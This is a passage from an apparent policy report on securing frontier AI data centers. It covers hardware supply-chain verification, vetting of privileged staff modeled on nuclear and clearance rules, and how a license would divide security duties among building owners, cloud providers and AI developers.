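Inspectors can improve their odds of finding altered boards by following up on late deliveries and damaged seals. If all ten altered boards arrived in one suspicious shipment of 2,000, inspecting half of that shipment would find at least one 99.9 percent of the time. A skilled attacker will try to avoid leaving such clues, so part of the sample should still be random. The operator should draw the sample from its own warehouse, because a dishonest supplier would send clean boards for inspection.

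### What automated checks miss

Software can check the firmware and identity of every board in a 100,000-board cluster each time the board starts. If ten boards carry hostile firmware and their roots of trust are sound, all ten should fail the check. Automated checks are therefore much better than sampling at finding a few altered devices.

These checks only compare a device with its maker's description of it. Someone who steals the maker's signing key can sign hostile firmware, and the devices will accept it. An attacker inside the company could also add that firmware's fingerprint to the list of known-good values, and the operator would then see all 100,000 devices pass.

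Sampling works better against a compromised maker, because the same hostile firmware may be on every board. A laboratory might need to examine only one board, although it would still have to recognize the firmware as hostile. A license could require an independent laboratory to build the firmware from the maker's source code and compare the result with what the maker shipped. The license could also require devices that accept firmware only with both the maker's and the operator's signatures, so that an attacker couldn't install hostile firmware by stealing just one signing key. Both measures need the maker's cooperation.

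Some hardware alterations leave the firmware unchanged. An X-ray may show an extra chip on a board, but finding a few altered transistors among billions requires destroying the chip and comparing its layers with the design files.

Attestation also fails if the keys behind it leak. The TEE.fail attack needed physical access to the server, but *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a way to extract a root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan processors using software alone.

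Defending against an OC5 attacker requires confidence in every company along the chip supply chain, including Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The paper, which discusses data centers that rival countries would both have to trust, finds it unclear how to achieve that confidence. Open-source processors are easier to examine but far slower. The paper also suggests that several layers of ordinary security might be enough even with insecure chips. This is plausible for theft, because a compromised accelerator would still have to get the weights past the limits on outgoing data, but those limits would not stop it from corrupting a training run.

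### Documented attacks and disputed claims

The clearest recent case involved a flaw in genuine firmware, not tampering. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed that attackers could remotely bypass the login on MegaRAC, BMC software that AMI supplies to several server makers. CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities on June 25. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* says it was the first BMC flaw in the catalog. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*, the official record, lists July 16 as the deadline to apply the vendor's fix or another mitigation, or to stop using the product if neither was available.

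CISA named no victims, so it is not publicly known whether attackers reached any AI clusters. The vulnerable software came from the real manufacturer, so a signature check would not have flagged it. A list of known-good firmware must therefore exclude versions with known flaws. Keeping it current is constant work, since *SysFuSS* (2026) counted 6,612 recorded firmware vulnerabilities over 13 years, about 500 a year.

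Counterfeit equipment has reached even the US military. In 2024, a federal court sentenced Onur Aksoy to six and a half years in prison for passing off old or lower-grade network devices as new Cisco equipment. The motive was profit, and the case did not establish any spying. In 2020, the security company F-Secure took apart two fake Cisco switches and found that both bypassed the process that authenticates their components, but it found no backdoor in either.

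States have also tampered with shipments. A 2010 National Security Agency document, which Edward Snowden leaked and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes staff intercepting network equipment on its way to targets, installing implants and repackaging it. Seals and serial numbers alone are therefore weak protection against a capable intelligence agency.

The best-known claim of hidden hardware remains unproven. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in October 2018 that Chinese agents had planted tiny chips on Supermicro server boards, and that the boards had reached almost 30 American companies, including Apple and Amazon. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and the Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt their denials. An investigations firm that Supermicro hired tested a sample of boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting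 and published another article in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board. The test doesn't disprove the story, because the sample could have missed a few altered boards, but a regulator should not treat the story as established.

### Limits on suppliers from named countries

A regulator can also exclude suppliers it distrusts. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps a list of companies and equipment it considers national security risks. In July 2026, it voted to bar US sales of devices containing key hardware from listed Chinese companies, according to CNA's *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms* (2026). *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes how the list has grown from specific suppliers to whole categories of foreign-made technology.

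In August, the FCC was trying to extend these limits to data center parts by drafting an import ban on new models of Chinese optical transceivers, which send data over fiber inside data centers. China Economic Review's *White House drafts ban on Chinese data center devices* (2026) says officials wanted to stop Chinese companies from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting service. *Trump's China crackdown could target AI data center gear* (Hendel and Desrochers, 2026) reports that industry officials worried about the ban's scope.

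*FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (Martindale, 2026) puts China's share of the world market for optical transceivers at 56 percent, while *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts it at two-thirds. Stanciuc adds that large American cloud companies might bear the cost of a ban. *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs* (Lee and Cheng, 2026) reports that Chinese transceivers had avoided the curbs by mid-September.

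The case for such bans is that a government can order a company under its control to alter products or hand over a signing key, and inspections may not reveal either. But a ban doesn't stop an intelligence agency from intercepting a shipment or bribing a worker in another country. It also leaves buyers with fewer suppliers and higher prices. A product's origin is also hard to define, since a company might assemble a part in Thailand using Chinese chips and firmware written in India.

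A license should therefore apply country limits most strictly to parts that can control other machines, such as BMCs, and to whoever writes and signs their firmware. Encrypting traffic would prevent a hostile transceiver from reading it, but the transceiver could still cut the connection, so the operator would need tested spares from another supplier.

### Buyers with little bargaining power

Operators may struggle to get vendors to cooperate with these checks. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that few vendors make the key AI hardware, so buyers have less bargaining power. Academics interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) said that hardware companies rarely have leading security laboratories stress-test their products. Another expert said that performance trades off against security and that it was "very difficult" to convince the companies.

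A license could strengthen buyers' position by requiring all operators to insist on the same terms when they buy hardware. The terms could include parts lists, firmware fingerprints, permission to dismantle samples and prompt warning of a leaked signing key. None of these requires a new chip design, so a regulator could impose them sooner than the hardware features discussed in the previous section.

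Thiergart and colleagues recommend using several suppliers where the market allows it, and taking extra precautions where it doesn't. With two brands of network card, a flaw in one affects only part of the cluster, but staff have twice as many firmware versions to track. Their draft also mentions the Trusted Foundry program, through which the US government obtains chips from vetted suppliers. Private companies can use the program only for government contracts.

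### The trial period and checks after repairs

A trial is worthwhile even if nobody has tampered with the equipment. Many defective chips escape factory tests and can produce wrong answers without warning, according to Guo and Tomlinson. During the trial, each accelerator can run calculations with known answers, and staff can load dummy weights of realistic size and watch for unexpected traffic. Thiergart and colleagues also want operators to test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, to confirm that the host can't read protected memory and that the chips reject unsigned firmware.

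Leaving 100,000 accelerators idle for a two-week trial would cost about $67 million, assuming $2 per accelerator-hour. The operator could recover some of this by running work that isn't sensitive during the trial. A hidden implant could stay dormant until the trial ends, so a clean result reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

The results also go out of date as staff replace parts. If staff replaced 20 accelerators a day, they would install 7,300 new ones in the cluster in a year. The license should specify which events require new checks.

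| Event | Checks before the machine handles weights again |
|---|---|
| Staff install a spare part | Serial number, firmware and attestation |
| A server returns from an outside workshop | The same, plus physical inspection and fresh firmware |
| A vendor issues new firmware | Signature and fingerprint, then a trial on a few machines |
| An outside customer has had full control of a server | Comparison and reloading of all firmware |
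| A supplier moves its factory or changes its packaging | A larger physical sample from the next deliveries |

Staff are most likely to skip these checks during emergency repairs. If a failed switch halts a training run, they will be tempted to install whatever replacement arrives first. The operator should keep enough checked spares for such repairs in locked storage on site.

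## Vetting staff with privileged access

Locks, network limits and hardware checks do little to stop an employee who is authorized to be in the building. A frontier compute facility needs people who can open servers, change permissions and switch off alarms. A license can require the operator to investigate these people before they start work and to limit what any one of them can do alone.

### Who counts as privileged

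Privileged staff are people whose physical or system access would let them copy weights, alter systems or disable protections. Job titles are a poor guide to who has this access, since a cleaner alone in a server hall may have more opportunity to cause harm than a senior manager who never logs in to the cluster.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, who must be vetted depends mostly on what a person is able to do. The rule covers anyone who enters protected areas without an escort, and anyone who could harm safety or security by electronic means, even from off site. It also covers guards, alarm operators and the officials who decide on access, since a spy among those officials could let in others.

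The numbers below are assumptions for an invented campus with about 100,000 accelerators that runs around the clock.

| Group | What a hostile member could do | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers whose code handles weights | Hide a leak in approved software | 500 |
| Hardware technicians | Open servers, swap parts | 400 |
| Building contractors who enter often | Plant a device, cut cooling | 300 |
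| Guards and alarm operators | Ignore an alarm, admit an outsider | 250 |
| Power and cooling staff | Shut down a hall | 200 |
| System, network and storage administrators | Copy weights, change permissions | 150 |
| Vendor engineers | Install hostile firmware | 150 |
| Key holders, software approvers and vetting officials | Release keys, approve bad code or bad hires | 50 |

The total is 2,000. Shift work accounts for much of it. Staffing one post at all hours takes about five people, so 250 guards and alarm operators fill only 50 posts. Occasional visitors can stay off the list if they are escorted, but their escorts then belong on it.

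### Government clearances

A clearance is the government's decision that someone may see classified information. The applicant fills out a form, the SF-86, about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators check the answers against records and, for a top-secret clearance, interview the applicant and people who know them. Officials then decide under the SEAD-4 guidelines, weighing factors such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability.

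People can't apply for a security clearance on their own. The *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) from DISA, which runs the Defense Department's networks, describes the usual route for cloud companies. The company needs both a facility clearance, which requires its top managers to hold clearances, and a contract that involves classified information. A developer that trains commercial models with private money has no such contract and therefore no basis for getting its technicians cleared. Clearances are also limited to US citizens, with rare exceptions.

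The wait for a security clearance depends on its level, the backlog and the applicant's history, and can last many months. Suppose a hypothetical campus with 2,000 cleared staff replaces a fifth of them each year, and each clearance takes nine months. About 300 new hires would be waiting at any time, and each would need an escort or work that doesn't require clearance.

The Defense Department's guide for cloud services sets a minimum background investigation for the people who run them at each impact level, the department's grade for the sensitivity of the data. The department doesn't require all of these people to have clearances.

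| Impact level and role | Minimum investigation | Who may have access |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Tier 1 | Anyone, including foreign nationals |
| IL4 | Tier 2 | US citizens, nationals and other "US persons", such as permanent residents |
| IL5, no access to customer data | Tier 2 | The same |
| IL5, access to customer data | Tier 4 | The same |
| IL6 (secret data) | Tier 3, with a Secret clearance | US citizens |
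| IL6, where misconduct could do government-wide or worldwide damage | Tier 5 | US citizens |

Tiers 2 and 4 are for public trust positions and Tiers 3 and 5 are for national security positions, so the tiers do not form a single scale.

Two rules in DISA's guide would suit an AI license. Administrators who receive extra rights only for the length of a task can have a lower-tier investigation if a supervising administrator has the higher one (Tier 2 under Tier 4 at IL5, or Tier 3 under Tier 5 at IL6). Cleaners and repair staff who enter server rooms need either an investigation or an escort. In both cases, the depth of the check depends on what the person could do unsupervised.

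### Vetting by the operator

The draft SL5 Standard gives every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. The company does the vetting itself.

| Level | Vetting | Duties the employee accepts |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1, ordinary corporate access | Disclosure form and basic checks, repeated every 18 months | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form and basic checks | The same |
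| SenL-3 | Deeper checks | Also reports foreign contacts, accepts limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the employee and references | Also gives notice of travel, accepts two-person approval |
| SenL-5, custodians of weights | The same interviews, repeated with the other checks every 13 months | Also follows special custody rules and restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's, but the answers are checked only against sources that a private company can lawfully use. The *Security Architecture Overview* calls the scheme the strongest feasible private-sector approximation of government clearances. Monitoring becomes more intensive at each higher level.

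SenL-5, the top level, is meant for the few people who have custody of weights, but the draft also requires it for anyone who enters a hardened zone without an escort. Several hundred technicians at the hypothetical campus would therefore need SenL-5 or constant supervision by someone who has it. A regulator should separate permission to enter hardened zones from permission to handle weights, or operators will be tempted to grant SenL-5 too freely.

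Operators could start this kind of vetting without waiting for a law or a classified contract. But a private investigator can't search intelligence files, and a false work history prepared by a foreign intelligence service is designed to pass private checks. An operator that is short of technicians also has a reason to approve doubtful candidates.

The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* describes a second path, a formal partnership in which the government investigates staff and decides who passes. It describes this path as the stronger one, though the partnership might need new legal authority. *Open Questions* does not resolve what would count as equivalent screening for non-citizens and foreign offices.

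### The nuclear model

Nuclear plants combine private decisions with government records. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a plant vets each person as follows:

1. The applicant consents in writing and discloses their personal history.
2. The plant verifies the applicant's identity, three years of employment, credit history and references from people outside the family.
3. The plant obtains a federal criminal record check. Under the U.S. Code's *Fingerprinting for criminal history record checks*, fingerprints go to the Attorney General through the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the operator pays.
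4. The applicant takes a standard psychological test. A psychologist or psychiatrist interviews those whose scores raise concerns and everyone in a critical job.
5. A reviewing official at the plant weighs the results and decides. Nobody gets unescorted access before then.
6. Afterward, colleagues must report worrying behavior, supervisors review each person yearly, and employees must report their own arrests.
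7. The plant repeats the criminal and credit checks within five years, or within three for guards, network administrators and others in key jobs.
8. A manager reapproves the list of people allowed into each vital area at least every 31 days.

If one plant denies someone access, no other plant may let that person in, even with an escort, until they complete the full vetting process again. AI developers have no comparable system, so an administrator dismissed by one company for suspicious copying could apply to another without the new employer learning why they were dismissed.

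| | Clearance | SL5 levels | Nuclear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Government officials | The operator | The operator, under federal rules |
| Records | Private and government, including intelligence | Private | Private, plus federal criminal records |
| Foreign nationals | Almost never | Possible, but screening standards unsettled | Allowed, with extra checks on status and foreign credit |
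| Needs a new law for AI sites | Probably, for staff without classified work | No | Yes |

The nuclear model is the best starting point for most of the 2,000 people. It can be used to vet foreign nationals, it doesn't depend on classified contracts, and the reviewing official works at the plant and can learn about problems quickly. Its main weakness is that the plant decides whether its own workers are trustworthy. The rule requires an audit of the program about every two years, and a bad hire could do serious damage between audits, so an AI licensing agency should also be able to overrule an approval.

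### What a good check still misses

Because hostile insiders are rare, even an accurate check can flag far more honest people than hostile ones. Suppose 2 of a facility's 2,000 staff are hostile, and a check catches 90 percent of hostile people and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest ones. On average, it flags 1.8 of the 2 hostile employees and about 100 of the 1,998 honest ones, so fewer than 2 percent of the people flagged are hostile. The check also has a 19 percent chance of missing at least one hostile employee.

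If the operator dismissed everyone flagged, it would lose 5 percent of its workforce and wrongly dismiss a hundred people. Requiring a second, independent check of the same accuracy to confirm each flag would cut the false alarms to about five. But an insider could then avoid detection by passing either check, and the chance of missing at least one insider would rise to 34 percent. The operator should therefore respond to a flag by restricting the person's access and looking more closely, and should plan for an insider who passes every check.

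The assumed 90 percent is also generous, because background checks rely on signs in a person's past, and an employee whom a foreign service recruits after they start the job may have none.

### The Ding case

Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer discussed earlier, had worked at the company for about three years before he began stealing its AI secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, he joined in May 2019 and started stealing when a Chinese startup was courting him.

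From May 2022, a Google engineer spent a year uploading files to his own cloud account, according to prosecutors quoted in Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking technology and the software that joins thousands of chips into one machine. In 2023 he founded a company in China, and that December, shortly before leaving Google, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

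A jury convicted former Google engineer Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. On September 1 he received a sentence of one year in prison minus a day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

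Neither a check at hiring nor the nuclear rule's five-year recheck would have caught the Google engineer in time, because he left less than five years after joining. A recheck every 18 months would have fallen in May 2022, just as the uploads began, and again in November 2023. The November check might have revealed his company, but he had taken hundreds of files by then. Monitoring uploads to personal accounts would have had a much better chance of stopping him early. The uploads continued for a year, even though the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

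Ding took designs and documents, not model weights. The clearest public case of an insider leaking a model is that of the French company Mistral, whose head said in January 2024 that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. Vetting only Mistral's own staff would not have prevented the leak.

### Limits on what one person can do

The two-person rule requires two authorized people for a sensitive action, such as exporting a checkpoint or entering a hardened zone. It stops a lone insider only if the second person understands what the first is doing. A guard who watches a technician replace a circuit board can't tell a genuine part from an altered one, so a second technician should watch instead.

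Two conspirators can defeat the two-person rule by approving each other's requests. Assigning partners at random makes this harder. Fifty people can form 1,225 pairs, so if two of them are hostile and the site makes five transfers a day, they would be paired about once every 245 working days. Because this delays a theft but doesn't prevent it, the operator should require a third approval, from a different department, for transfers of complete weight files.

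Splitting duties also limits the damage an insider can do. An operator should have different people run servers, approve software and hold keys. Badge administrators should not be able to erase door logs, and vetting officials should not approve candidates they recruited.

Monitoring has to cover authorized actions, since an insider rarely needs to break in. Warning signs include bulk copying, logins at odd hours and visits to server racks without a repair order. NIST's control catalog notes that a pattern of conflict with coworkers precedes some insider crimes. Many honest people also have conflicts at work, so this kind of evidence should prompt a conversation or a review of logs before anyone loses access.

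Departures need a fixed procedure:

- The operator ends the person's access before announcing a dismissal, or at once when someone resigns to join a competitor.
- Staff collect badges and security tokens, and change every shared password and key the person knew.
- Investigators review the person's downloads and transfers over at least the past two years. A 90-day review of Ding's uploads would have found nothing, because they had ended seven months before he left.
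- Contractors' employers report departures the same day.

### Foreign researchers and discrimination

Strict vetting could drive away the people who build the models, whom China is also recruiting. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. Of researchers who published at leading AI conferences, 38 percent had earned their undergraduate degrees in China.

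On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department required a license before any foreign person could use two Anthropic models. The company couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, and its own foreign employees lost access too. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30.

Just Security recommends matching the depth of vetting to each person's access. Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models would also face questions about foreign contacts, and the few who could move raw weights would get the closest scrutiny. Arms-export rules already contain a model for such questions in Section 126.18, which permits certain transfers to foreign employees if the company screens them for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel or continuing business ties.

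This is a good answer for researchers, but a facility license would mostly cover technicians, guards and administrators, whom an operator can more easily recruit locally. A citizenship rule would restrict hiring less for those jobs, although it might not screen out many risky staff. A rule that required US citizenship would not have excluded Chenguang Gong, a dual US and Chinese citizen who, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California reports, received 46 months in prison for stealing trade secrets from an American developer of military sensors. He had transferred more than 3,600 files.

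Citizenship limits also raise a legal problem, because federal law bars employers from rejecting people for their national origin and restricts citizenship requirements unless a law, regulation or government contract demands them. An operator that imposed such a limit on its own could therefore be sued, but a license condition might provide the legal basis. Questions about foreign contacts and travel can also discriminate in practice, because an engineer with parents in Shanghai will travel to China more often than one with parents in Ohio. The operator should ask everyone the same questions and record the reasons for its decisions, and the licensing agency should check whether rejection rates differ by national origin without good cause.

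### Privacy and whistleblowers

California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, limits secret background checks. When an employer uses an outside firm's investigative report, state law requires the employer to tell the candidate in writing, get the candidate's authorization and let the candidate request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

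The concern is reasonable for intelligence material but weaker for everything else. Nuclear plants must let applicants correct inaccurate information. If they deny someone access, they must disclose the information behind the decision to that person on request, with sources' names removed if necessary. They must also offer an impartial internal review. Congress could therefore limit any override of state law to defined jobs and counterintelligence findings. Whether monitoring is feasible in California and Illinois is a separate question, which *Open Questions* lists as unsettled.

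A monitoring program built to catch spies can also identify an employee who contacts a regulator or a journalist about safety. A company could then withdraw the person's access on security grounds, which in these jobs amounts to dismissal. This could happen even at a well-intentioned company, because a manager may mistake a critic for a security risk.

A license could reduce this danger by letting staff report to the agency through a channel the operator can't monitor. The channel should accept text but not large files, to keep staff from using it to send out model weights. If an operator withdraws someone's access within a year of their report, the agency itself should review the decision. An insider might file a report to gain this protection, so the person's access should stay suspended during the review, but their pay should continue.

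### What only government can supply

An operator can interview candidates, watch its systems and enforce a two-person rule by itself. For several other things it depends on the state:

- a search of federal criminal records by fingerprint, which nuclear plants have because Congress provided for it
- intelligence about foreign services' approaches to particular people
- clearances for key staff who have no classified contract, including those who must read a secret threat annex
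- legal authority for citizenship limits and for exceptions to state privacy law

The US government may help companies vet their staff. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies, and it lists personnel vetting among the forms of assistance. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* goes further, proposing that CISA and the Defense Department's vetting agency design a screening process for AI staff, with exceptions to employment law where necessary and faster clearances for key people.

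The vetting agencies could withhold sensitive files and send the operator only a recommendation. That would protect their sources, but the operator couldn't judge the evidence and the candidate couldn't rebut it. A licensing law should let a cleared reviewer outside the agency examine disputed cases. It should also set a deadline for the agency's answer, perhaps 60 days, after which the new hire could start work under escort. Otherwise a backlog of federal checks could leave a site without enough technicians to run it safely.

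## Dividing duties among building owner, cloud provider and AI developer

The staff at a frontier compute facility often work for different companies. A guard may work for the building's owner, a server technician for a cloud provider and an engineer for the AI developer. A license therefore has to specify which company is responsible for each security duty.

### Common arrangements

Four arrangements are common:

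- One company owns the building, runs the machines and trains the models. It may still hire outside guards and repair staff.
- A company installs its own servers in a leased building. The landlord usually supplies the power, cooling and outer security.
- A cloud provider owns or leases the building, installs the servers and rents computing power to a developer, whose staff may never enter the site.
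- Many tenants put their racks in one building and share its power, cooling and network connections, which is called colocation.

Colocation accounts for more than 90 percent of public data centers worldwide but only about a fifth of global computing capacity, according to *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, Lawfare, 2026).

### The Abilene campus

At the campus in Abilene, Texas, the building owner, cloud provider and AI developer are different companies. The campus is the flagship of Stargate, a program to build AI infrastructure across the United States. A joint venture of the builder Crusoe, the investment platform Primary Digital Infrastructure and funds managed by Blue Owl paid for its eight buildings, according to Crusoe (2025). The whole campus has one long-term tenant, a large cloud company that Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion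 Data Center Development* (2025) does not name. The tenant is almost certainly Oracle, which owns the AI chips and runs its cloud service there. OpenAI uses the chips, which draw about 824 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

Crusoe manages at least the first two buildings, according to its law firm, Paul Hastings (2024), so it probably controls their outer doors, power and cooling. Oracle controls the servers and their firmware. OpenAI controls its models, its training code and its employees' accounts.

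Microsoft took over a construction project next to the campus OpenAI uses, after OpenAI declined to pursue it (O'Brien, 2026). Crusoe is building both campuses, and Microsoft's will have two data center buildings and a power plant (Crusoe, 2026). A contractor who works on both could carry information or equipment between two competing AI companies.

### Shared responsibility and inherited controls

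Under shared responsibility, a supplier and its customer divide security duties between them. According to *Securing Critical Infrastructure for the Public Sector* (Thatcher and Aslam, 2025), the colocation company Equinix handles the physical and environmental security of its buildings and expects customers to do the rest. For defense cloud services, DISA puts the provider's and the customer's technical duties in separate guides, and the division of duties depends on the type of service. A customer who rents bare servers typically maintains the operating system, while one who rents a finished application leaves that to the provider.

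An inherited control is a requirement that one organization meets by relying on another's protection. For example, OpenAI doesn't need its own fence at the Abilene data center if the existing one meets the standard. Equinix gives customers security documents from an independent assessor, and some cloud providers reuse them in their applications to FedRAMP. With this kind of reuse, a building with 50 tenants needs one assessment of its guards instead of 50.

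A tenant may record a control as the landlord's job and never check it. A mistake in the landlord's assessment also affects every customer that relied on it. A license should therefore allow a company to rely on a supplier's control only if the supplier's assessment is recent, covers the building in question and lists what the company still has to do.

Some of these divisions are hard for outsiders to judge. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025) contains its lease of a 150-megawatt building in North Dakota to the cloud provider CoreWeave. The landlord must supply guards around the clock, keycard entry and video surveillance. Those systems must also meet the terms of a separate schedule, but Applied Digital left it out of the public filing, so a regulator would need the full text.

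### Who should owe each duty

A license for a site like Abilene could divide the work as follows.

| Duty | Building owner | Cloud provider | AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Maintains fences, gates and outer doors | Secures server halls and racks | Confirms that the site meets the model's security level |
| Guards | Employs them and runs the alarm room | Decides who may enter the halls | Reports at once when its visitors lose permission |
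| Power and cooling controls | Operates and secures them | Sets automatic shutdown limits for servers | Keeps checkpoints so that training can resume |
| Firmware | Checks building controllers | Checks servers, network cards and management controllers | Withholds keys from machines that fail attestation |
| Network | Protects cable routes into the building | Separates customers and caps outgoing data | Approves large exports |
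| Encryption keys | No access | Protects the hardware that holds them | Decides who can release them |
| Weights | No access | Stores only encrypted copies | Decides where copies may go |
| Staff checks | Guards and building contractors | Administrators and technicians | Researchers and engineers |

The owner has more power over the computing than the table might suggest, because its cooling and fire suppression systems can shut down the servers. Under the Applied Digital lease, CoreWeave must also order its connections to telecommunications carriers through the landlord, and the cables must run through designated rooms in the building. Anyone who controls those rooms could cut or tap the cables, although encryption would keep any tapped data unreadable.

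### The three-way Trust Dilemma

Guo and Tomlinson describe a "Trust Dilemma" among users, model owners and data center operators. Users want to keep their data private. Model owners have to protect their weights and algorithms. Operators have to protect the site from malicious code and attacks by their customers.

Meeting one party's needs can make it harder to meet another's. An operator that inspects a developer's programs for malicious code may also see the developer's weights. If the developer hides its programs from the operator, as confidential computing allows, the operator has to look for outward signs of an attack, such as unusual traffic or power use. When users keep their prompts secret from the developer, it is harder for the developer to spot someone copying a model through thousands of queries.

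A license can't remove these conflicts, but it can specify what each party may see. For example, the operator might see how much data a program sends and where, but not the contents. The developer could give the operator a signed list of approved programs, so the operator can stop anything else from running.

### Hostile customers on nearby machines

An attacker may be able to rent space beside its target in a shared data center. Shah and Feldman warn that an American company could be training its most advanced models one rack away from a Chinese tenant bound by Beijing's intelligence laws. Short-term local contractors often swap servers in these buildings. A tenant or technician with regular access could plant a listening device nearby or replace a part with an altered one.

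A hostile customer can also attack through shared machines. Guo and Tomlinson list several ways:

- breaking out of a virtual machine to reach the server beneath it
- reading data that the previous customer's work left in an accelerator's memory
- inferring secrets from side effects of another customer's computation
- drawing power or producing heat in ways that disrupt neighbors

A customer who rents a whole server may be able to plant hostile firmware that stays there for the next customer.

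The physical danger is probably lower at the largest training sites, where one customer often occupies the whole building. It is greater at smaller sites that serve finished models, especially abroad, where Shah and Feldman consider tampering much easier. No neighboring tenant is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights.

A license could forbid other customers' programs on any server that holds frontier weights. This would cost money, because dedicated servers sit idle when demand falls. If shared servers were busy 80 percent of the time and dedicated servers 60 percent, the provider would need a third more servers to do the same work.

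In a shared building, the licensee should also know who owns each neighboring company and receive notice before a new one moves in. The landlord's list of tenants may be incomplete. For example, Applied Digital's lease with CoreWeave provides for CoreWeave's customers to install their own equipment in the halls CoreWeave rents.

### Choosing the licensee

American law does not specify which company should hold a license. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) finds no comprehensive federal framework for data centers, only overlapping rules on investment, data, exports and supply chains. H.R. 8711, introduced in May 2026, would require CISA to identify data centers that count as critical infrastructure, according to ArentFox Schiff's *From Server Farms to Security Concerns, Government Oversight Is Redefining Data Center*. Congress would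 still have to decide how to divide duties among the companies at a site.

Three incidents show how the possible designs differ. In the first, a thief enters a server hall with a contractor's stolen badge. In the second, a flaw in the cloud provider's software lets one customer read another's data. In the third, a developer's engineer uses authorized access to copy weights.

| Who holds the license | Stolen badge | Flaw in cloud software | Engineer copies weights |
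|---|---|---|---|
| Building owner | The owner can cancel badges and retrain guards | The owner can't see or fix the software | The owner has no control over the engineer |
| Cluster operator | The operator can act only if its lease lets it direct the guards | The operator can fix the flaw | The operator can limit exports but can't vet the engineer |
| Each company, for its own part | The owner answers for the badge, the provider for the rack locks | The provider answers | The developer answers for the engineer, the provider for export limits |
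| One lead licensee, for everything | The lead answers, then claims its costs from the owner | The lead answers, even if another company wrote the software | The lead answers, even if another company employs the engineer |

Licensing only the owner is simple, because a building is easy to find and can't move. But the owner may be a group of investors with no access to the servers, and fining them won't fix flaws in the cloud software. Licensing only the cluster operator covers more of the technical protections but leaves gaps in perimeter security and in the developer's internal security.

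Licensing each company for its own part puts every duty on the company that can perform it. The weakness is that an attack can exploit failures by more than one company. For example, a thief with a stolen badge could open a poorly locked rack and plug a device into the management network because the owner failed to cancel the badge and the provider left a network port open. Each company could then argue that its own mistake would have been harmless without the other's.

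With a lead licensee, the regulator doesn't have to settle that argument before acting. It can order one company to fix the site and leave the companies to divide the cost. But the lead would answer for people it can't control. Oracle can't discipline an OpenAI researcher, and a small cloud provider may have little influence over a large developer. A lead might also demand a high price for accepting the risk.

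The best design is a lead licensee combined with direct duties on the other two companies. The cluster operator should lead because it usually has contracts with both the owner and the developer. The developer would also be a reasonable choice, since it knows how dangerous its models are and decides where to send them. But one cluster may serve several developers, which would give the site several leads that could issue conflicting orders.

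The developer should have its own license duties that apply wherever its models are stored or run. It would have to vet its engineers and keep weights away from sites below the required security level. If one of its engineers copied weights, the developer would be responsible for the engineer's actions, and the operator would be responsible only for any failure of the export limits. The regulator also needs authority to inspect all three companies and give them orders, so that a slow or uncooperative lead company can't block it.

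Licensing also has to account for corporate changes. In March 2026, CoreWeave transferred its lease of one North Dakota building, and temporarily moved two halls of another, to a wholly owned subsidiary, according to The Energy Mag's *Applied Digital Modifies Ellendale Data Center Leases Following CoreWeave Credit Upgrade*. The parent company guaranteed the subsidiary's obligations. Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2026) says the purpose was to improve the tenants' credit. If a license had covered only the parent, the new leaseholder would have been unlicensed. A licensing law should require approval before such transfers and make parent companies answerable for their subsidiaries' security duties.

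### Contract terms a license would have to force

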